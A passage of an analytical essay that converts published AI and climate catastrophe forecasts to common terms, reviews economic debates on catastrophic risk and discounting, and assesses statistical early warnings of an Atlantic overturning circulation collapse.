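The next decade's risk is then about 0.02%, a fifth of what the even split gives. Extending a constant rate beyond 2100 instead underestimates the risk. In Hausfather's medium emissions scenario, the chance of reaching 4°C is about 3% by 2100. A constant rate would raise it to 5% by 2150, but the climate model gives about 25%.

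McAleese added up Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and similar state risks and got about 0.003% a year. He concluded that humanity could delay superintelligent AI by 1,000 years without much of this risk accumulating. Correcting the climate estimate would strengthen his argument for a delay of a decade or two, since the early risk is smaller than he assumed. The argument is much weaker for a delay of 1,000 years, because it applies an estimate for one century to ten centuries.

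### From a tenth of humanity to all of it

Extinction by 2100 would have to include a five-year period in which more than 10% of people die, which is the threshold for a global catastrophe. Otherwise, at least 21% (0.9^15) of the people alive today would still be alive after the 15 five-year periods to 2100. An extinction estimate is therefore a minimum for the probability of global catastrophe by the same date, and a catastrophe estimate is a maximum for the probability of extinction.

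Calculating an actual figure requires a distribution of death tolls, which gives the probability of each possible number of deaths. In the tournament, these distributions differed by hazard and date. The superforecasters' median extinction estimate for 2100 was 18% of their median catastrophe estimate for AI, 9% for non-human causes such as asteroids, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. For AI, the ratio was 1% for 2030 and 4% for 2050. A rule for converting catastrophe estimates into extinction estimates for one hazard or date would therefore be badly wrong for another.

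Researchers often assume that large death tolls follow a power law, in which the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. If a hazard has a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity and the factor is 10, it has a 0.2% chance of killing everyone. A factor of 3 gives 0.7%, and a factor of 100 gives 0.02%. Nobody knows the factor for climate change, or whether a power law holds, since it may be much harder to kill the last few million people than the first few billion.

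Clancy had to assume that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%. Under these assumptions, the experts' figures imply that each person's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic is 0.046% once such weapons become easier to make. If the larger pandemics killed 50% on average, that chance would be 0.066%.

Some estimates cannot be converted to deaths. In the MIT study, financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe, and Ord's 10% for AI includes permanent loss of control without mass death. Ord's figure can serve as a maximum for the probability of extinction from unaligned AI, but it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the probability that a tenth of humanity dies.

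### Scenarios and causes

The panel estimated the AI risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If rapid progress has a 10% chance and slow progress has a 90% chance, the overall risk is 2.8%, as calculated earlier. If each has a 50% chance, the overall risk is 6%. The panel gave no estimate for moderate progress, but if that risk lies between the other two, the overall risk must be between 2% and 10%, however likely each rate of progress is.

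For climate change, the weights are better known than the risks they multiply. The illustrative mix of emissions scenarios used earlier gives a 3.3% chance of more than 4°C by 2100. Let h be the chance of a global catastrophe if warming exceeds 4°C, and m the chance if it doesn't:

P = 3.3% × h + 96.7% × m

No study has estimated h or m, but we can use the formula to find which values would make the two risks equal. If h is 50%, m would have to be about 0.4% for the risk from climate change to match the panel's 2% for slow AI progress. To match the 10% for rapid progress, m would have to be about 7% even if warming above 4°C made catastrophe certain. Most of the disagreement about how climate change compares with AI is therefore about how dangerous moderate warming is, which m measures.

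Studies of extreme warming can't provide a value for m. For Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), 51 superforecasters estimated outcomes including crop yields and deaths from heat, floods and drought in a world 7°C warmer by 2100. Such warming is so far above even Hausfather's high scenario that it can add very little to the overall risk.

The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that climate change will be a cause of human extinction by 2100. Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), the public version of the question, counts climate change as a cause if it is necessary for extinction, even if it isn't sufficient. More loosely, it also counts climate change if it is an essential part of one set of causes that together are sufficient, even if another set would have been sufficient too. For example,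 if warming ruined harvests and the resulting war caused extinction, climate change would meet the looser test even if the two countries were about to fight over something else.

The 1% for climate change is higher than the 0.38% chance the tournament's superforecasters gave AI of causing extinction by 2100, which would reverse the usual ranking if taken at face value. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was also 1%, so anyone who consistently held both 1% estimates would have to believe that climate change was necessary in practically every case of extinction. More likely, the two groups reasoned differently about a tiny probability, and the broad rule included wars and pandemics.

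Broad rules also count some catastrophes under both hazards, such as a nuclear war that would not have happened without both a drought and an AI system's false alarm. If the risk of a catastrophe involving AI is 5% and the risk of one involving climate change is 2%, the risk of a catastrophe involving either could range from 5%, if AI is involved in every climate catastrophe, to 7%, if the two never overlap. A narrower rule would need an estimate of that overlap, which none of the surveys collected. It would also have to separate misalignment from other AI failures, because a false alarm can come from an ordinary error.

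### When one hazard changes the other

AI and climate change are also competing risks, so whichever happens first can change the chance of the other. Climate projections usually describe a world that AI has not transformed. If AI killed everyone in 2050, a climate catastrophe in 2080 could cause no human deaths. AI could also make people much better at coping with warming. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. Richer countries can also afford more cooling, sea walls and imported food.

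Suppose that without any such change climate change would have a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, with 0.2 points of that before 2060 and 1.8 points after. By 2060, AI has a 10% chance of having caused extinction and a 40% chance of having created an abundance that removes four-fifths of the remaining climate risk. The climate risk is then

0.2% + 1.8% × (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 1.2%

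The correct total is 11.2%, not the 12% obtained by adding the original 2% to AI's 10%. If AI's growth instead doubled the remaining climate risk in that 40% of cases, perhaps by raising emissions or weakening international cooperation, the climate risk would be 2.5%.

Clancy corrected the pandemic forecasts for this effect. From the experts' answers, he estimated a 25% chance that AI transforms the economy by 2100 and a 5.1% chance of extinction from something other than a pandemic. That leaves about a 70% chance of a world roughly like today's. He divided 10.25% by 70% to get a 14.6% risk of an engineered pandemic in such a world. This overcorrects, because it ignores pandemics that happen before the world changes. If both risks have constant rates, the pandemic risk is about 12%. Clancy's shortcut would be more accurate for climate change, since most of the risk comes late in the century,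 after AI has had decades to change the world.

Climate change could also affect AI risk. McAleese suggests that people suffering severe climate damage might be desperate enough to try risky technologies and would find it harder to agree to slow them down. But more than a third of the AI risk in the panel's and the tournament's forecasts falls before 2050, when the world will have warmed much less than it will have by 2100. AI is therefore more likely to change climate risk than the reverse.

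### Why 15% minus 10% is not the climate risk

Under rapid progress, the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for 2100 were 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. As with the tournament's medians, subtracting one from the other is unsound. Two invented panels of three experts show how far off the resulting 5% could be:

| Expert | Any cause | AI | AI's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
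| Panel 1: A | 6% | 4% | 67% | 2% |
| Panel 1: B | 15% | 14% | 93% | 1% |
| Panel 1: C | 40% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| **Panel 1: median** | 15% | 10% | 67% | **2%** |
| Panel 2: A | 36% | 24% | 67% | 12% |
| Panel 2: B | 15% | 3% | 20% | 12% |
| Panel 2: C | 11% | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| **Panel 2: median** | 15% | 10% | 67% | **12%** |

Both invented panels match all three medians the institute published, including the 67% share, but the median for everything other than AI is 2% in one and 12% in the other. The institute could find the actual median by subtracting each expert's AI estimate from that expert's total and publishing the median of the differences. That figure would still combine climate change with nuclear war and pandemics.

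Medians can still set an upper limit on the estimates for climate change. A forecaster's probability of a climate catastrophe can't be higher than their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, so a group's median for climate change can't be higher than its median for any cause. In the 2022 tournament, the median for any cause by 2100 was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts, so their medians for climate change could be at most 9% and 20%.

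### The common table

The estimates for 2036 in the table below assume a constant rate between a group's forecast dates and treat the group's medians as one person's beliefs. Some figures are marked "at least" or "at most" because extinction by 2100 would involve a global catastrophe. None of the figures is corrected for competing risks.

| Estimate | Global catastrophe by 2036 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
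|---|---|---|---|
| AI: panel, slow progress | 0.4% (converted) | 2% (reported) | At most 2% (converted) |
| AI: panel, rapid progress | 2.2% (converted) | 10% (reported) | At most 10% (converted) |
| AI: panel, 10% weight on rapid progress and 90% on slow | 0.5% (converted) | 2.8% (converted) | At most 2.8% (converted) |
| AI: tournament experts | 1.8% (converted) | 12% (reported) | 3% (reported) |
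| AI: tournament superforecasters | 0.2% (converted) | 2.1% (reported) | 0.4% (reported) |
| AI: Hubinger | Over 10% (converted) | Over 10% if one transition, over 54% at a constant rate (converted) | Over 10% if one transition, over 54% at a constant rate (converted) |
| Unaligned AI: Ord | Not convertible | Not convertible | At most 10% (converted) |
| Misalignment: MIT study | Not convertible | Not convertible | Not convertible |
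| Climate: Ord, direct risk only | Not convertible | Not convertible | At most 0.1% (converted) |
| Climate: superforecasters, as one necessary cause | Not convertible | At least 1% (converted) | 1% (reported) |
| Climate: maximum from tournament superforecasters | Not convertible | At most 9% (converted) | At most 1% (converted) |
| Climate: maximum from tournament experts | Not convertible | At most 20% (converted) | At most 6% (converted) |

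Converting the AI estimates to the same event and period does not eliminate the disagreement between them. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question under the same rules, but their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of almost six. Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is more than four times even the panel's estimate under rapid progress.

AI also ranks above climate change over the next ten years, as long as climate risk grows with warming. If the climate hazard rate doubles every 25 years, about 5% of the climate risk through 2100 falls by 2036. Climate risk through 2100 would then have to be about 38% to match the tournament experts' AI risk by 2036, but they put the risk from all causes combined at 20%. To match the superforecasters' AI risk, it would have to be about 5%, more than half of their total catastrophe risk for this century. A climate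 risk that high is possible under a broad attribution rule, but under a narrow rule it is hard to reconcile with their 4% for nuclear war.

Neither risk ranks higher for 2100 under every conversion. Most AI estimates for a global catastrophe are between 2% and 12%, and the available limits on climate risk are too wide to show whether it is higher or lower. For extinction, the tournament experts' 3% for AI is higher than the 1% for climate change even under the broad rule, while the superforecasters' 0.4% for AI is lower. Ord's hundredfold ratio between the two risks depends on his own definitions and can't be applied to deaths. A ranking by deaths would need an estimate of how likely 2–3°C of warming is to kill 800 million people within five years.

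## Weighing near and distant catastrophes in economics

Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI and climate risks even without agreed estimates of either. Economists usually approach such decisions with cost-benefit analysis, in which they multiply each possible loss by its probability, give less weight to losses in the distant future, and compare the total with the cost of prevention. This method works well for flood walls and road repairs but is much harder to apply to a loss with no obvious upper limit.

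### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. It depends on how people value consumption, meaning everything they use and enjoy, net of climate damage, and on how little people can learn about extremes from limited data.

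An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. If C is consumption, with today's level set at 1, economists often write the value of a small extra amount as

marginal utility = C^(−η)

The number η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar, or marginal utility, falls as people get richer. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility grows without bound.

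Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, large falls are so improbable that expected marginal utility is finite. In practice they estimate the width from limited observations, and the true width could be larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only as a power of their size. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

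Each time log consumption falls by one more unit, which is a 63% drop, marginal utility grows by a factor of e², or 7.4, if η is 2. Going from a fall of 10 units to a fall of 11 changes the contribution to the expected value by these factors:

bell curve with a known width of 1: 0.00003 × 7.4 = 0.0002

power law with an exponent of 11: 0.35 × 7.4 = 2.6

The sum is finite with the bell curve, because each step adds far less than the one before, but infinite with the power law, because each step adds more. Taken literally, the infinite sum implies that people should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

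Weitzman avoided an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived this minimum from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. For an individual, this is very roughly 100 years' consumption. Weitzman thought the figure for civilization as a whole might be far higher. If it is 1,000 years' consumption and η is 2, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 years' consumption, they would give up 33%. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to civilization, which nobody knows how to measure.

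### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, objected that the theorem needs special conditions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that many uncertain situations do not meet them. He gave a simpler version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). Suppose that, near zero, the probability density of consumption is proportional to C^k. Expected marginal utility is then finite only if

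k > η − 1

If η is 2, a k of 1.5 gives a finite answer and a k of 0.5 gives an infinite one, although both tails are fat. Weitzman gets an infinite answer because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-zero consumption much more likely than either value of k does.

Nordhaus also criticized the assumption that marginal utility has no limit. Under Weitzman's utility function, which has no minimum, people would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. The theorem also doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the worst outcomes would be irrelevant to the decision, however much they added to the expected loss.

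Nordhaus then found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. This evidence is weak for climate change, because no economy in the historical record has undergone several degrees of global warming. His objections to unlimited marginal utility are much stronger.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed in 2011 that marginal utility must have a limit. He added that, once it does, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. Some illustrative figures from Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, show how. At a greenhouse gas concentration equivalent to 700 ppm of carbon dioxide, his two distributions give these chances of eventual warming:

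| Warming | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C or more | 25% | 29% |
| 10°C or more | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The fat tail puts more probability on extreme warming but less at 5°C. If all warming between 5°C and 10°C does the same harm, and warming above 10°C does a larger fixed amount of harm, the thin tail gives the higher expected loss unless the larger harm is at least 2.3 times the smaller one.

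Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that infinity was never the main point. Economists can remove it by capping marginal utility, cutting off the tail or setting a minimum level of consumption, but the policy they recommend then depends on where they set the limit. Weitzman thought standard climate models hid this problem by assuming mild damage. In one version of Nordhaus's own model, 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures.

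Nordhaus had also suggested that people could learn more and change course later. Weitzman answered that carbon dioxide stays in the air too long for this to be safe. If the concentration peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after a thousand years. This is a good argument against simply waiting, though it does not determine how fast to cut emissions. Weitzman showed that cost-benefit analysis can be unreliable for catastrophes, but he did not show that climate policy is worth almost any price.

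### Runaway computers and the question of rank

If the theorem applies to climate change, it might apply equally to other hazards. Weitzman accepted this and listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", among others. He answered that each may deserve its own analysis, and that other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change. This is a sound reply to anyone who uses the other hazards to dismiss the theorem, but it does not show that climate change is the worst of them.

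Weitzman believed that climate change was more worrying than other possible catastrophes, though he said this might be "little more than raw intuition". He compared it in detail with two of them, genetically modified crops and asteroids. He doubted that modified crops would overrun wild plants, because evolution has already tried countless genetic changes. Astronomers know a lot about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. He argued that such knowledge thins the tail of the probability distribution in both cases. He made no similar comparison with the risk from computers. Later evidence on climate sensitivity suggests that his guess of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming within about two centuries was far too high.

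By his standard, AI might even rank first, because researchers have less evidence about it than about the climate. But ranking hazards by how little we know about them would put the least studied one first, which was Koehler's objection to Ord's reasoning. Two infinite expected losses can't be ranked. Once there is a minimum level of consumption, the comparison depends on how likely each hazard is to push people below it and how much prevention would cost. The 83% in Weitzman's example would be the same whether heat or AI ended all life. The theorem therefore gives no ground for ranking either hazard above the other.

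### Discounting the future

Even when the losses are finite, economists have to compare losses at different dates. They usually discount, which means giving a future loss less weight for each year of delay. The Ramsey rule gives the yearly rate:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's welfare merely because it comes later. The parameter η is the same as in the dismal theorem, so ηg is the reduction that applies because people in the future will be richer and losing a dollar will matter less to them.

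A consumption loss in t years has a weight of exp(−rt). A loss in 10 years therefore counts more than an equal loss in 74 years by these factors:

at 1.4% a year: exp(0.014 × 64) = 2.4

at 4.5% a year: exp(0.045 × 64) = 18

At the higher discount rate, a 1% chance of a loss in 2036 counts as much as an 18% chance of the same loss in 2100. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a near AI disaster or a distant climate disaster looks worse, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

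The lower rate follows from a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%. These are close to the assumptions of the Stern Review, a report for the British government that called for deep and early cuts in emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that this advice depended decisively on the review's low discount rate. A δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 1.5% would give a rate of 4.5%.

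Part of this dispute is ethical. Someone who thinks a death in 2100 is as bad as a death today sets δ at or near zero. Others set it higher because people care less about the distant future, as their saving and borrowing suggest. Data on saving can measure how impatient people are, but they can't settle whether a government should be equally impatient on behalf of people who have not been born.

How rich people will be in 2100 is a factual question. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, ηg would be so large that ordinary climate losses late in the century would count for almost nothing today. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 would give a discount rate of −0.5%, and later losses would count for more than earlier ones. A catastrophe can itself cause such a decline, so it is a mistake to discount its victims' losses as if they had grown rich. The choice of η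 is partly factual and partly ethical, since η reflects both how people behave toward risk and how much a government should care about inequality.

The full rate is also wrong for some kinds of harm. Weitzman points out that if more consumption cannot make up for a loss, as with damage to health or nature, only δ should apply. If economists treat deaths this way, the factor of 18 applies to lost income but not to deaths. A death in 10 years would then count 1.07 times as much as one in 74 years when δ is 0.1%, and 2.6 times as much when δ is 1.5%.

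Uncertainty about the discount rate increases the weight on distant losses. Someone who gives even odds to 1.4% and 4.5% should average the weights that the two rates produce, not the rates. The average weight is 0.75 for a loss in 10 years and 0.20 for one in 74 years, so the nearer loss counts about 3.9 times as much. This ratio is much closer to the 2.4 given by the 1.4% rate alone than to the 18 given by the 4.5% rate, because the higher rate adds very little to the average weight after 74 years.

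The risk of human extinction also works like an addition to the discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A 10% risk spread evenly over 74 years adds 0.14 percentage points. This addition accounts for the possibility that nobody will be alive to suffer the later loss, whereas δ reflects impatience.

### How much AI risk is worth accepting?

Economists have used the same tools to ask how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth from AI. In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered an AI technology that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep the consumption level they have reached.

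Another year of use adds 10% to consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing lives, which are worth v times a year's consumption. People should continue as long as

0.10 > 0.01 × v

and stop when v reaches 10. Jones started v at 6. If η is 1, it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If η is 2, extra consumption loses its appeal much faster. People should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

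Jones also considered an AI system that cures diseases. People would then be trading some risk to life for longer lives, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. This makes a larger extinction risk acceptable, even if η is high.

Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one in which AI runs the economy. If the AI system has the right goals, growth rises to 30%. If it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. With a yearly time preference of 3%, they calculate the highest probability of misalignment that a government acting for everyone should accept. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with one changed assumption:

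| η | Highest acceptable risk | Same, if people today consume 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The large drop between the first two rows occurs because utility has a ceiling when η is above 1, however much wealth grows. When η is 0.7, utility has no ceiling and the expected benefit of aligned AI is infinite, so the government should accept any risk short of certain extinction, which is the reverse of the dismal theorem.

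Growiec and Prettner regard an η above 1 as realistic and use 1.5 in their main case. But their acceptable risk of 0.28% also depends on how much people consume today. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level people already have more than 99% of the highest possible utility, so even enormous growth can add almost nothing. If people today consume 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk rises to about 6%. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, fall between these two limits.

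Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI system that starts out with the right goals but goes wrong after 50 years. In their main case, the acceptable probability of this delayed extinction is about 1.2%, more than four times the limit for immediate extinction. Almost all of the difference comes from discounting, since a 3% rate over 50 years gives a factor of exp(0.03 × 50), or about 4.5. Someone who rejects pure time preference would have no reason to be so much more tolerant of the delayed disaster.

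Growiec and Prettner then ask what people should pay to remove the risk if they can't stop AI development. Even with an η of 1, which makes people relatively tolerant of risk, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year. They contrast this with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and conclude that it spends far too little. The 87.5% figure is the most that people should pay to eliminate the risk completely. It doesn't show how much risk another billion dollars of research would remove, which a government would need to know before choosing a budget.

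In a 2025 paper, Jones estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce AI risk. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. Even allowing for uncertainty about whether the spending would work, he found that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk was justified under most of his assumptions. That is a small fraction of what Growiec and Prettner say people should be willing to pay, but vastly more than $50 million.

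### Several catastrophes at once

People could not spend 87.5% of their consumption on AI safety and another 83% on preventing a climate catastrophe, even if each payment were worthwhile on its own. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a government can make serious mistakes by assessing catastrophes one at a time, because each large prevention project changes the value of the others.

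In their model, catastrophes strike at random and reduce consumption. If η is 2, a project that people would fund with up to a fraction w of their consumption, forever, has a benefit of B = 1/(1 − w) − 1. A project that actually takes a fraction τ has a cost of K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1. The benefits of different projects add up, but the costs multiply, because each new project takes its share from people whom the earlier ones have already made poorer. The best set of projects has the highest value of

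(1 + sum of the B values) / (product of the 1 + K values)

Take two invented hazards. People would pay up to 50% of their consumption to prevent a pandemic, and doing so costs 20%. They would pay up to 30% to prevent nuclear terrorism, which costs 25%. Considered separately, both projects are worth their cost. The formula gives:

| Projects | Calculation | Equivalent permanent rise in consumption |
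|---|---|---|
| Pandemic only | 2 / 1.25 | 60% |
| Nuclear terrorism only | 1.43 / 1.33 | 7% |
| Both | 2.43 / (1.25 × 1.33) | 46% |

The government should prevent only the pandemic. Preventing both would leave people worse off than that, although each project passes its own cost-benefit test.

The effect depends on how much the projects cost. If each cost 1% of consumption, the government should fund both, and assessing them separately would lead to the same decision. Spending 1% of output on AI safety, as Jones suggests, would hardly change how much a government should spend on climate change. Martin and Pindyck's warning applies to drastic measures, such as giving up most of the growth that AI might bring while also rebuilding the energy system within a few years.

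Extinction risks interact in the opposite way, because preventing one is worth more when people are likely to survive the others. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and then removing the other raises it to 100%. The effect is small at lower probabilities. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction and climate change had a 2% chance, removing the climate risk would raise the chance of survival by 1.8 percentage points with the AI risk present and by 2 points without it.

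## Early warning of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

Nordhaus suggested that people could learn more about climate change and adjust course later, which works only if they get a warning while they can still act on it. Researchers have looked for such a warning in the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that may have a tipping point. In 2023, two researchers published a predicted date for the AMOC's collapse.

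### What the circulation does and why it might collapse

Warm, salty water flows north in the upper Atlantic. It loses heat to the air in the seas around Greenland and Iceland, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. The northward flow is about 17 million cubic meters a second, or 17 sverdrups, and it carries heat from south of the equator toward Europe.

Salt helps the water sink by making it denser. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north. The surface water there becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the circulation weakens further. A warmer sea surface or meltwater from Greenland could start this process. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that a circulation of this kind can have two stable states, one strong and one very weak, and can flip between them.

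A collapse would cool Europe and make it stormier. In the most extreme case, it could end arable farming in Britain, according to the Royal Society's *Atlantic overturning* (2021). ICCI's *Potential Physical Early Warning Signs of Atlantic Ocean Circulation Collapse* also lists flooded Atlantic coastlines and swapped wet and dry seasons in the Amazon. As with extreme warming, the death toll would depend mostly on how societies coped with failed harvests.

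None of the newest climate models that the IPCC assessed in 2021 showed an abrupt collapse this century, as *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes. The IPCC called a collapse before 2100 very unlikely, which it defines as a probability of at most 10%. But it had only medium confidence in this, down from high confidence in its previous assessment. The models may make the circulation too stable, partly because they represent sinking water and melting glaciers poorly.

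### Critical slowing down

As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect researchers call critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble nudged from the bottom of a bowl takes longer to roll back if the bowl is flatter. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) credits a 2004 paper by Held and Kleinen, among others, with looking for critical slowing down in climate data.

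Let x be the difference between the circulation's strength and its normal level. The simplest model is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of random disturbances such as storms, and dW is the random push during a short time dt. Disturbances add σ² dt to the variance of x in each short interval, while recovery removes 2λ dt times the current variance. The two balance when

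variance = σ² / 2λ

The correlation between x at one moment and x a time Δt later, called the autocorrelation, is exp(−λΔt). If λ falls from 1 to 0.25 a year, the statistics change as follows:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover from half of a disturbance | 0.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Correlation between one year and the next | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Variance | 0.5σ² | 2σ² |

Researchers can therefore look for a loss of stability in past fluctuations without knowing where the tipping point is. But other changes can produce the same signal. Doubling σ also quadruples the variance, so a few stormier decades could look like a weakening recovery. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ in this model, but it rises if the disturbances last longer.

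### A date for the collapse

Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, which is too short a time to track changes in variance and autocorrelation. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) instead used the surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, because this region tends to cool when the currents bring it less heat. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average warming of the sea surface worldwide, because the region would otherwise warm faster than the global average. Both statistics, calculated in moving 50-year windows, rose above their natural range around 1970 and stayed there.

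To get a date, they assumed that the circulation follows a standard equation for systems that lose their stable state:

dX = [d − A(X − m)²] dt + σ dW

X is the circulation's strength, A and m are constants, and d is the distance to the tipping point. As long as d is positive, there is a stable state at m + √(d/A) and an unstable one at m − √(d/A). When d reaches zero the two merge and disappear, and the circulation collapses. Near the stable state, the recovery rate is

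λ = 2√(A × d)

If d shrinks by the same amount every year, λ² falls along a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives the date. The best-fitting line starts in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057. A second method, which fits the whole equation to the data at once, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037–2109.

These dates are sensitive to small choices. The range was 2025–2095 when the study first appeared, according to ScienceBlog. In *Author Correction*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) then fixed a coding error that moved the estimate by eight years. Subtracting the global warming trend once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice delays the estimated collapse to 2123. The Ditlevsens acknowledged that the true uncertainty is larger if their equation leaves out something important, and that the collapse might be only partial.

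It is also doubtful that the linear trend will continue. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, point out that the warming influence of carbon dioxide has grown roughly linearly since 1850, but would continue to do so only under SSP5-8.5, the emissions scenario that modelers now consider implausible. If emissions grow more slowly, the Ditlevsens' reasoning implies a later collapse.

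### How well researchers can measure the signal

A good warning method needs a signal that researchers can measure well and that has an established link to the failure. The warning must come early enough to act on, and the system being observed must not be able to alter the signal.

The temperature record has measurement problems. Ships took few readings in the nineteenth century, and the method used to fill the gaps in the Ditlevsens' data set produced values that vary too little. As readings became more frequent, the variance would have risen even if the ocean had not changed. Ben-Yami and colleagues compared this data set with several others, and it was the only one in which the variance rose over the whole period.

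Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the Ditlevsens' method to the alternatives. With the same temperature measure, the estimated collapse moved from this century to after 3000, depending on the data set. With another common measure of the circulation, it moved beyond 4700, and some versions gave no collapse. They put the full range at 2050 to infinity, so the method does not provide a usable date. Autocorrelation and the recovery rate are less sensitive to gaps in the data than variance is, and they still show a statistically significant loss of stability. This supports the weaker claim that the circulation recovers more slowly than it used to.

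The longest continuous series of direct measurements comes from instruments moored across the Atlantic at 26.5°N. *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution* (Xing, Elipot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circulation there weakened by 0.09 sverdrups a year between 2004 and 2023, with a margin of error of 0.08. Over 19 years that is 1.7 sverdrups, or about 10% of the flow, but the margin of error allows for a decline of anywhere from 1% to 19%.

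Xing and colleagues found stronger declines on the western side of the ocean at three of four latitudes, but at 26.5°N a strengthening in the east offset much of the western decline. The results also depend on the method. At 16.5°N, the usual calculation assumes no flow at a depth of 4,950 meters and shows no significant trend. Xing and colleagues measured the flow relative to a depth of 1,000 meters and found the steepest decline of all.

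*Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90% confidence would take 29–67 years of data from the instruments at 26.5°N. Detection would therefore come between 2033 and 2071, and the later date is after the Ditlevsens' estimated date of collapse.

Recent studies still disagree about the longer record. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds that the circulation has not weakened. In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the evidence. Their most contentious question was whether the circulation has weakened since 1850, according to MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*. The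 experts broadly agreed that it will weaken as the world warms, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose".

### Whether the signal predicts a collapse

No instrument has ever recorded a collapse. Climate records from the last ice age show abrupt changes that researchers have linked to the circulation, but the experts at the workshop considered the evidence for total collapses weaker than it once seemed. The link between slowing down and collapse therefore depends mostly on theory and simulations.

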